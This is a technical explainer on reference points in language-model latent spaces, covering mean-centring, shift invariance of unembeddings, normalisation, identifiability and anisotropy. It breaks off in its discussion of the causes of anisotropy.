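# Whether a language model's latent space has a meaningful centre, and how the neutral point moves with the prompt

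## What could "the centre" of a latent space mean?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it represents the text as lists of numbers. Each list contains thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the model's latent space. Researchers study this space because properties of a text, such as its emotional tone or the truth of a statement in it, are reflected in where the points lie. But saying that a point lies far out in the "angry" direction requires a reference point to measure from. This could be the zero vector, an average over many texts, or the point that a blank input produces. These are different points, and switching between them can reverse a finding.

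### From text to points

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual version. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block computes a vector from the current token and the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block computes another from the current token's vector alone. Neither result replaces what was there before. The layer adds both:

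new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) visualizes the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 32,000 points, one per token per layer. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, defines a model's latent space as the whole family of its hidden-state spaces. Any "centre" is thus the centre of a particular layer, and the centre of layer 10 may be far from that of layer 20.

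After its last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It holds one vector per token, and together these vectors form the unembedding. The model takes the dot product of the hidden state with each vector, multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results, to get one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole calculation as softmax(W · LN(h)), where h is the last hidden state, W the unembedding and LN a normalisation.

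Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range, and modern models apply it before every block as well as at the end. Layer normalisation subtracts from a vector the average of its own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. Beginners easily confuse this average, a single number computed from one vector, with the average vector over many texts. Some models, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction and only divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Both operations are relevant to whether zero is special to the network itself.

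### Points, directions and angles

The length of a vector, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and it equals the point's distance from zero. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, but it does depend on the origin, because it is calculated from the angle between the lines that run from the zero vector to u and v.

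A direction differs from a point in having no location. North is the same direction in Lima as in Paris. Much research on latent spaces rests on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which concepts correspond to directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they take a concept to be. Their analysis shows which measurements need a centre and which can do without one. Suppose that somebody adds the same vector t to every hidden state:

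- The difference between any two states stays exactly as it was, so a concept defined as a displacement ("from calm to angry") needs no centre.
- A probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a hidden state as a weighted sum plus a constant, gives the same readings as before once its constant absorbs the shift.
- The cosine between two raw states changes, and no constant repairs it. If the analyst first subtracts the mean of the set, the cosine is safe again, because the mean has moved by t too.

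Yao and colleagues also discuss a version in which a hidden state equals a base vector b plus some amount of each concept. The centre is then an explicit term in the formula, b, but the formula doesn't specify what b is.

### Six candidates

The simplest candidate is the origin, the vector whose coordinates are all 0. A hidden state is the sum of the contributions of the embedding and the layers, so it lies at the origin only if there are no contributions or they cancel out. Its distance and direction from the origin are the size and direction of that sum. Ning and colleagues chose the origin as their reference point. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, but skipped the usual subtraction of the mean so that the origin would stay in place in their plots.

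The grand mean is the average hidden state at one layer over a large and varied body of text. It represents what the hidden states at that layer have in common across texts. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) model each hidden state from a set of similar texts as the sum of a scaled behaviour vector, a bias vector shared by all activations, and noise. They estimate the bias by averaging activations over a sample of training text. They reason that this bias carries no information about any particular text, so they subtract it, a step called mean-centring.

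An average over a narrower set of states, such as those from one language, one prompt or one position in the text, is a conditional mean. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits every hidden state into four parts: the global mean, a part for the token's position, a part for the text it belongs to, and a remainder. The position part for the tenth token is the average over all texts at token ten, minus the global mean. A conditional mean describes what is typical for one kind of input, and the remainder is specific to the individual case. The remainder is usually large. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped the hidden states of 14 models by which token came next and found that 79 to 91 per cent of the variance lay inside the groups (69 per cent in one exception), so even the average of all the states that precede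 the same token describes any one of them poorly.

What zero means on an averaged scale depends on what was averaged. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about each of 171 emotions, averaged the hidden states for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Zero therefore represents the average emotional story, not a text without emotion. They then used emotionally neutral transcripts as a second reference set, removing from the emotion vectors the main directions in which those transcripts varied. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeats the procedure on one of Google's Gemma models and calls the mean over the 171 emotions the "grand mean", though it is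 a conditional mean in the sense above. The replicators had to assemble their own neutral transcripts because Anthropic had not published its set.

Instead of averaging, one can give the model a neutral input and use the resulting hidden state as the centre. The aim is to find what the model represents before a particular context has acted on it. The most extreme choice is an input with no content, such as an empty string or "N/A". Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, used a less extreme one. They placed about a thousand words in the sentence "Thinking of the following concept: w." and took the hidden state at each word as its reference. Then they swapped in sentences that asked for the feelings the word evokes, or for a typical situation involving it, and measured how far and in which direction the state moved. Each word has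 its own neutral state in this design, so there is no single neutral point.

The fifth candidate is the set of hidden states where a probe for a single concept gives a probability of one half. A common kind of probe computes a score s = w · h + b from a hidden state h, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is one half when s is 0. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe for factuality on yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the true answer. Where s is 0, the model leans neither way on factuality, or at least the probe detects no lean. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the states where s is 0 form a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, and every concept has its own surface. It would take 4,096 independent probes to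 pin down a single point where all of them give one half, and an additional probe would generally give a different value there.

The last possible centre is the model's default behaviour, meaning what it does when nobody asks for anything special. A chat model has a clear default, the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to be. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) located this default by averaging the model's hidden states over its answers to 240 questions, with either no instruction about its character or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

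These candidates need not coincide. An average depends on the mix of texts that go into it. If nine texts sit at height 1 on some concept and one sits at height −1, their mean is 0.8, while the midpoint between the two groups is 0. Lu and colleagues measured a disagreement of this kind when they had three models play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed the mean over those roles. Along the main direction in which the roles differed, the default assistant sat only 3 per cent of the way in from one extreme. Taking the average role as the centre therefore makes the assistant extreme, while taking the assistant as the centre puts nearly every role on the same side of it.

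### The same two vectors from four places

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 100 − 1 = 99, and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Measured from the origin, they point in almost the same direction. Their mean is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in exactly opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1.

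The cosine changes with the reference point. Measured from (9, 0), the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Measured from (10, −5), they become (0, 6) and (0, 4), which have a cosine of 1. The distance between them is 2 in each case, so whether they count as "similar" or "opposite" depends on the reference point.

Any two distinct vectors point in exactly opposite directions when measured from their midpoint, so their opposition doesn't show that the mean is a truer centre than the origin. Abrahao proves the general rule. Vectors add up to zero once their common mean is subtracted, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That square equals the sum of all the squared lengths plus all the dot products between different vectors, so the dot products must cancel the squared lengths. If K centred vectors have equal length,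 the average cosine between them must be −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three and about −0.01 for a hundred. Abrahao had earlier read such averages as evidence of learned structure, but withdrew that reading because they follow from the subtraction whatever the model has learned. The opposition in the example is therefore meaningful only if (10, 0) is the mean of a large body of text to which the two vectors belong, and not just of the pair.

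Real data behave much like the example. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks the average position, in a 384-dimensional space, of texts that AI agents wrote over two months. The cosine similarity between consecutive snapshots was about 0.96 when measured from the origin and between 0.36 and 0.39 when measured from the grand mean. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between cluster centres in Pythia-160m, a small research model, fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after centring. The fall shows that a common offset had inflated the first figure. But Abrahao's rule gives roughly the second figure for many vectors of similar length, so that figure is weak evidence that the clusters spread out evenly.

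Centring can also distort comparisons between texts. If a text is close to the mean, subtracting the mean leaves only a short vector. Scaling all vectors to the same length then magnifies small accidental differences between typical texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns against combining centring with this scaling when one group of texts is more typical than another, and describes a set of short stories for which the combination reversed a real effect.

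### What it would take to have a centre

Asking whether a latent space has a meaningful centre raises two questions. One is whether any reference point is privileged, meaning that the model's own computation singles it out regardless of the analyst's purpose. Yao and colleagues offer a useful test. Sometimes one can rewrite a network's weights so that its internal vectors change while every output stays the same. A quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of those particular weights, not of the function the model computes. A privileged centre would have to keep its role through all such rewritings.

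The other question is whether the reference point stays fixed when the prompt changes. Suppose a factuality probe gives a true statement a score of 2 and a false one a score of −2. A new prompt might add the same vector to both hidden states and raise the scores to 7 and 3. The probe would then classify both statements as true, but the true one would still score 4 points higher, and subtracting 5 from each score would restore the original values. The zero point has moved, but the direction still separates true from false as it did before. If the new prompt instead gives the true statement −2 and the false one 2, subtracting a constant can't restore their order, and the direction no longer separates true from false as it did before.

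## Does the network itself treat the zero vector as special?

Under the test that Yao and colleagues propose, a centre is privileged only if it keeps its role when someone rewrites the network's weights without changing its outputs. The simplest rewrite to try is a shift, which adds the same vector to every vector of a given kind. A language model computes its output from the final hidden state and the unembeddings. Zero is an arbitrary point for the unembeddings, because shifting all of them leaves the output unchanged. It is not arbitrary for the final hidden states, because shifting them usually changes the output.

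### Shifting the unembeddings

Take a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, whose unembeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the final hidden state h be (1, 2). The logits are 1 and 2, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Now add c = (3, 3) to both unembeddings, which makes them (4, 3) and (3, 4). The logits rise to 10 and 11, but the probabilities are still 0.27 and 0.73. For any unembedding u,

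(u + c) · h = u · h + c · h

The extra term c · h is the same for every token, so it multiplies every token's exponential by e^(c · h), which cancels when softmax divides by the total.

The cosine similarity between the two unembeddings, meanwhile, has risen from 0 to 0.96, though their difference is still (1, −1). A finding that two tokens have similar unembeddings, measured from zero, may therefore reflect only how the weights were stored. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of language models, centres the unembeddings by default when it loads a model. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, give a short proof that this does not change the probabilities. Two researchers who load the same model with different tools can therefore report different cosines for the same pair of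 tokens.

The choice of zero point can still matter in practice because computers round numbers. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, subtract the mean unembedding μ from every unembedding. The average logit for a hidden state h is μ · h, so the subtraction makes the average logit 0 for every hidden state. It leaves the probabilities, the training loss and its gradients unchanged. It also tends to keep the logits small, and computers round small numbers less coarsely than large ones. For example, if one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, the first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding 128.5 down to 128 reduces it to 0.091. The researchers trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. As the learning rate rose, training broke down first in the models without any countermeasure,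 whereas the centred models had no significant instabilities.

Two design choices break the symmetry. Some models use the same vectors to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, so shifting the output vectors also changes the input. The 
second design choice is to cap the logits. Google's Gemma 2 passes each logit l through the function 30 · tanh(l/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. This function compresses logits more the further they are from zero, so zero is a special value in such a model. For example, logits of 30 and 0 become 22.8 and 0, but adding 30 to both beforehand gives 28.9 and 22.8. The gap shrinks from 22.8 to 6.1, which changes the probabilities.

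### Shifting the hidden states

Adding a vector t to the hidden state gives

u · (h + t) = u · h + u · t

and here the extra term differs from token to token. With the original unembeddings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding t = (2, 0) moves h from (1, 2) to (3, 2). The logits become 3 and 2, and the two probabilities swap places.

If the output layer has biases, which are learned constants added to each token's logit, they can cancel the shift. In the example, biases of −2 and 0 would bring the logits back to 1 and 2. Many language models have no biases in this layer. Without them, a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged only if it changes all the logits by the same amount. Adding t = (1, 1) does this in the example, where the logits go from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3. But if the vocabulary has a third token with unembedding (0, 0), its logit stays at 0 while the other two rise, and its probability falls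 from 9 to 3.5 per cent. In general, t must be at right angles to every difference between two unembeddings. If those differences span the space, meaning that together they reach every dimension, only t = 0 meets this condition. A real vocabulary is large enough for the differences to span the space. The models that Stollenwerk and colleagues trained had vocabularies of 50,304 tokens, many more than the number of coordinates in a hidden state.

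Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved how much freedom is left. Suppose that two models have hidden states of the same size, no output biases, and identical probabilities for every input. Suppose also that the hidden states span the space, and that the differences between unembeddings do too. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix A and one vector c for which

- each unembedding u in the first model corresponds to Au + c in the second, and
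- each hidden state h corresponds to A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose.

The hidden states of the two models share an origin, because multiplying zero by a matrix gives zero. The unembeddings may not, because of the shift c. If the output layer has biases, the hidden states may also differ by a constant shift. Lee and Kondor point out that this extra freedom comes from the biases and not from softmax.

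Zero is the only point that every such matrix leaves fixed, since a suitable A can move any other point to any location except zero. The mean hidden state over a body of text moves with the states. An analyst needs the same texts to find it again in the second model, but needs no texts to find zero.

Lee and Kondor also ran a numerical check, using random unembeddings for 10 output classes in 32 dimensions and 1,000 random hidden states. Across 100 random choices of A and c, no probability changed by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. This confirms that the listed transformations leave the probabilities unchanged, but not that they are the only ones that do. The differences between the ten unembedding vectors span at most nine dimensions, so in this set-up one could also shift the hidden states freely in the remaining 23. Only the proof supports the claim that no other transformations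 work, and it assumes that the differences span the whole space.

Theorems of this kind belong to the study of identifiability, or how far a model's outputs determine its internals. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens when the spanning condition fails or the two models have hidden states of different sizes. For example, if the hidden states fill three dimensions but all the differences between unembeddings lie in a plane, the output depends only on the part of the hidden state in that plane. Between two equivalent models, this part can differ only by an invertible linear map, which keeps zero fixed. The part outside the plane can differ in any way, including by a shift. The outputs therefore determine the origin only in the directions that affect them.

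The theorems assume that two models agree exactly, and separately trained models never do. Marconato and colleagues add that training can't produce exact agreement by making both models match the real distribution of text, because a softmax model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability and many strings never occur in real writing. In Lee and Kondor's approximate version, if the logits of two models typically differ by ε, their hidden states typically differ by at most ε/σ after the best linear alignment, where σ measures how strongly the logits respond to the direction that affects them least. The guarantee is weak when σ is small. These results apply only to the last hidden state, because the proofs rely on the simple form of the output layer.

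### What normalisation does to a shift

A shift of the residual stream passes through LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The table shows what each does to some small vectors, leaving out any learned scale or bias.

| Input | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) |
| (2, 4, 6) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) |
| (11, 12, 13) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (0.91, 1.00, 1.08) |
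| (5, 5, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

For (1, 2, 3), LayerNorm subtracts the average coordinate, 2, and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.82. Adding 10 to every coordinate raises the average by 10 too, so the output is the same. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes LayerNorm as removing the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1) and scaling what remains to a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Zero and (5, 5, 5) therefore give the same output, and LayerNorm singles out the whole line through zero in that direction, not just zero itself. Adding (3, 0, 0) to (1, 2, 3) does change the output, to (1.22, −1.22, 0). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, shifts along (1, 1, …, 1) leave the output the same, but shifts in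 the other 4,095 dimensions can change it.

RMSNorm does treat the zero vector as special. It divides each vector by its root mean square, which is 2.16 for (1, 2, 3). All points on a ray from zero therefore give the same output, and these rays meet only at zero. Adding the same vector to every state before RMSNorm can't be undone by a later bias, because the number RMSNorm divides by varies between states.

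Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. They suspected that LayerNorm works well because it ignores the scale of a vector, not because it ignores a common shift, and in their experiments RMSNorm did as well or better. The two operations give the same result when a vector's coordinates average zero, or equivalently when the vector is at right angles to (1, 1, …, 1), and this seems to be close to the usual case. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through five models with LayerNorm and two Llama models with RMSNorm. In both groups the hidden states were on average at right angles to (1, 1, …, 1), so subtracting the mean makes little difference in practice.

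Each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, but the stream keeps its length, which affects how much later layers can change its direction. Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns the vector by 45 degrees, while adding it to (10, 0) turns it by about 6. The same contribution from a layer therefore turns the state less the farther the state already is from zero. Gupta and colleagues found that the states grow longer from layer to layer, to an extreme degree in some models.

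### What the model predicts at zero

If the vector that reaches a bias-free output layer is zero, every logit is 0 and all tokens are equally likely. With 50,304 tokens, each has a probability of about 0.002 per cent. A residual stream at zero gives the same result in a model whose RMSNorm has no learned shift, as in the Llama family. It generally doesn't in a model with LayerNorm, which adds a learned shift, β, after normalising. The logits at zero are then u · β, so some tokens are more likely than others.

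Equal token probabilities at zero don't imply that zero represents no concept, because the vocabulary may contain more words for some concepts than for others. If it held 300 cheerful words and 100 gloomy ones, the next word at zero would be three times as likely to be cheerful as gloomy. A probe's output at zero need not be neutral either. At h = 0, its score is its constant, b, and b = 2 would give a probability of 0.88 that the concept is present.

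States close to zero are not neutral either. RMSNorm turns (0.01, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (−0.01, 0) into (−1.41, 0), exactly as it would if the inputs were a thousand times longer. Two nearly identical states on opposite sides of zero can therefore reach the next block as opposite vectors of full length. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which weakens this effect for extremely short vectors.) Before any learned rescaling, RMSNorm places every nonzero state on a sphere centred on zero with radius √d, where d is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the radius is 64.

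### Which changes are mere redescription

Yao and colleagues turn considerations like these into a rule for reporting results. A claim about representations should state the kind of object it concerns (such as a displacement or a probe), the procedure that produced the object, the property being claimed, and which transformations count as mere redescription. These transformations must form a group, meaning that the set also contains the inverse of each transformation and the result of applying any two in succession. The claimed property must hold under all of them. The group must include every rewriting that the architecture allows without a change in output.

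The latent space has a zero if the group includes only linear maps, because every linear map preserves it. If the group includes shifts, the space is affine, meaning that subtracting one point from another gives a displacement but no point is the origin. For unembeddings under an ordinary softmax, the architecture requires the group to include shifts. It doesn't require this for the final hidden state of a bias-free model, provided that the spanning condition holds, so claims about distance from zero are legitimate there. The analyst may still prefer a claim that holds under shifts, since Yao and colleagues judge the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds.

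Shifting the whole space changes neither a concept's displacement nor the weights of a probe with a constant term, but stretching the space changes them differently. Suppose that the displacement and the probe's weights are both (1, 1), and someone doubles the first coordinate of every hidden state. The displacement becomes (2, 1), but the probe needs weights of (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before. The cosine between the displacement and the weights falls from 1 to 0.8, although the probe's score still rises by 2 along the displacement. Researchers often compare probes with steering vectors by cosine, and Yao and colleagues object that this assumes a particular geometry, which researchers usually don't state.

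One reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact even if other sets would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that a finding about that geometry describes those weights and the training that produced them. In their view, anyone who wants to generalise must first show that the geometry recurs across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do. A finding about one set of weights is enough for an engineer who monitors a single deployed model, because that model has a definite zero and definite averages, but it doesn't support a claim about how language models in general represent emotion or truth.

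### Choosing coordinates by convention

Physicists use "gauge freedom" to mean the ability to change a description without changing what it describes. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applies the idea to hidden states. Multiplying every state by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged. Cain did this to two small image classifiers. In the one for handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two states changed by 0.13 on average, and each state kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. In the one for photographs, the cosines changed by 0.05, and the nearest neighbours changed about as much as in the digit classifier.

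These results don't apply unchanged to a transformer's residual stream. Stretching one coordinate of the stream would change the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, and the next layer's weights couldn't compensate. The model's weights can compensate for rotating the whole stream or scaling it uniformly, once RMSNorm's learned rescaling is merged into the neighbouring weights, and neither operation changes angles measured from zero. Attention blocks allow a wider range of transformations. Attention compares tokens through dot products between two sets of vectors, queries and keys, and in the basic design one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries if one transforms the keys to match. Yao and colleagues show that the cosine between two keys is therefore not a property of the function the model computes. All of these transformations are linear, so they leave the zero vector fixed.

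Cain suggests settling the matter by convention, with whitening as a natural choice. Whitening rescales the space so that the states spread equally in all directions, but the result depends on the point from which the spread is measured. Cain's formula averages hhᵀ, the products of a state's coordinates with one another, which measures spread around zero. Cain calls this a covariance, though that term usually refers to spread around the mean. For the familiar pair (10, 1) and (10, −1), Cain's version divides the first coordinate by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Subtracting the mean first would make the two vectors opposite and leave no variation in the first coordinate. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) includes this subtraction in its definition of whitening. It also notes that rotating whitened vectors gives another whitened set with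 the same dot products. Whitening therefore determines the angles between states but not the axes, and the analyst has to choose the centre.

Another version takes its scale from the unembeddings, multiplying each hidden state by the square root of their covariance matrix. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) adopts it from earlier work by Park and colleagues as one of two options; the other leaves the hidden states unchanged. The covariance measures spread around the mean unembedding, so adding c to every unembedding doesn't change it. The length of a hidden state in the new coordinates is the standard deviation of the logits across the vocabulary. None of Lee and Kondor's transformations changes this length, because they shift all the logits by the same amount, if at all. The length is 0 at the zero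 vector, where the model gives every token the same probability.

The calculation counts every token in the vocabulary once, however rare it is. Weighting tokens by frequency would produce a different covariance and therefore different lengths and angles, which would also be unchanged by the same transformations. Zero would be the origin under either weighting, but which of two hidden states is closer to it could depend on the weighting.

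## Where do a trained model's representations lie relative to zero?

A trained model's hidden states are centred well away from zero, even though zero has a special role in the step that turns the final hidden state into probabilities. Most of the states lie in roughly the same direction from zero, so even those from unrelated texts tend to have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this tendency anisotropy.

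### From word vectors to hidden states

Before transformers, researchers used word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, studied a popular method that learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Training moves a word's vector towards the neighbour vectors of words that occur near it and away from those of randomly drawn words, called negative samples. They trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words and found that the word vectors occupied a narrow cone and the neighbour vectors pointed the opposite way. Drawing more negative samples made the word vectors align more closely with their mean. GloVe, a similar method without negative samples, produced no such cone.

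The cone had little effect on how well the vectors matched human ratings of word similarity. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean vector, the correlation with the ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath reported that trained word vectors share a large mean vector and a few dominant directions, which reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. Removing both improved results on tasks that use the vectors. In 2019, Ethayarajh found anisotropy throughout the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, models in which a word's vector depends on its context.

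### Displacement and uneven spread

A common measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between randomly paired state vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses it together with the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Both are near 0 when the vectors point in all directions and near 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. In a large set of vectors of equal length, the average cosine is the square of the mean-norm ratio, so an average cosine of 0.25 means the average vector is half as long as each individual vector.

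"Anisotropy" can also mean that the points vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) describes IsoScore, which measures how evenly the points spread around their own mean and doesn't change when the whole cloud moves. A round cloud far from zero therefore gets a perfect IsoScore despite an average cosine near 1, while a long, thin cloud centred on zero gets a poor IsoScore despite an average cosine near 0.

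Real models combine displacement from zero and uneven variance in different ways. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran sentences in ten languages through 21 models. In the six they present as representative, the average cosine between random states was between 0.86 and 0.99. It was 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model, and Qwen3-8B, a newer multilingual one. But it took 3,477 directions to cover 98 per cent of the variance in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B, so the two clouds of states have very different shapes despite their equal cosines. Only the displacement bears directly on where a cloud's centre is.

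### How far from zero

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured the displacement at each layer of GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B. They ran web text through each model in 512-token stretches and averaged the hidden states of each of the 1,000 most frequent token types (distinct vocabulary entries) to get a centroid for each type. They then averaged the 1,000 centroids. In the table below, "distance" is how far this overall average lies from zero, "spread" is how far a type's centroid lies from the overall average, and "ratio" is spread divided by distance.

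| GPT-2 layer | Distance | Spread | Ratio | Gemma-2 layer | Distance | Spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 2 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 0.80 | 7 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 58.9 | 48.1 | 0.82 | 8 | 64.7 | 56.8 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.69 | 14 | 114.5 | 72.3 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 |
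| 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

Between layers 1 and 12 of GPT-2, the distance from zero grows elevenfold, from 35 to 379, while the spread grows about fourfold. In Gemma-2 the distance grows from 25 to 424. The ratio of spread to distance is more informative than the distance alone, because normalisation removes the overall length before each block. The average cosine between centroids is roughly 1/(1 + ratio²), which gives about 0.6 for most of GPT-2's layers and 0.92 for its last. In Gemma-2 the estimate rises from 0.10 at layer 0 to 0.70 at layer 26.

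These figures describe the centroid of each type. Individual states scatter around those centroids, so they form a wider cloud, relative to its distance from zero, than the centroids do. The calculation also counts each type once, however often it occurs, so its midpoint isn't quite the grand mean over the text.

Gemma-2's high ratio at layer 0 means that its input vectors are nearly centred on zero and that its layers create most of the displacement. Shravan compared the input vectors of six recent models and found something similar in most of them.

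| Model | Average cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan measures anisotropy by the length of the mean vector and calls GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. The cosines don't support this. If the vectors within each model have equal lengths, GPT-OSS-120B's cosine of 0.05 implies that its vectors are about 98 long, more than four times as long as their mean. SmolLM2's mean is only a tenth as long as GPT-OSS-120B's, but it is about two thirds as long as a typical SmolLM2 vector, so SmolLM2's vectors are displaced further from zero relative to their length.

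Displacement also occurs in models that aren't transformers. Mamba replaces attention with a running state that it updates at every token. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, gave a Mamba model with 130 million parameters ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets. The final running states had an average cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. Averaging the model's outputs over all the tokens of each sentence instead gave 0.453, or about 63 degrees. How large the displacement looks can therefore depend on which vectors are taken from the model. It also depends on the text, since the averaged outputs had a cosine of 0.9966 on 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark.

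Wagh and Singh describe the final states as collapsed. A classifier they trained on these states to recognise acceptable English put all 1,043 test sentences into the same class. But another classifier distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 79.0 per cent accuracy using final states, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 84.4 per cent with the averaged outputs. States that point in almost the same direction can therefore differ in informative ways, although these differences barely affect their cosines.

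### What moves the cloud away from zero

Researchers have proposed several causes, which account for different parts of the pattern.

**Token frequency** could displace the unembeddings. Each training example moves the correct next token's unembedding towards the current hidden state and all other tokens' unembeddings away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every update pushes its unembedding away from the hidden states. This repulsion resembles the effect of negative samples on word vectors. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) attributes an explanation of this kind to Gao and colleagues (2019).

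Under plain gradient descent, though, these pushes don't move the average unembedding. Each token's step is proportional to its target (1 for the correct token, 0 for the others) minus its predicted probability, and these differences sum to zero. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and the first is correct, the differences are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. Adam, the usual training algorithm, can make the steps sum to something other than zero because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If it rescaled the three steps to 1, −1 and −1, they would sum to −1, and the average unembedding would drift away from the hidden states. Holmström and colleagues list Adam among the proposed causes of anisotropy.

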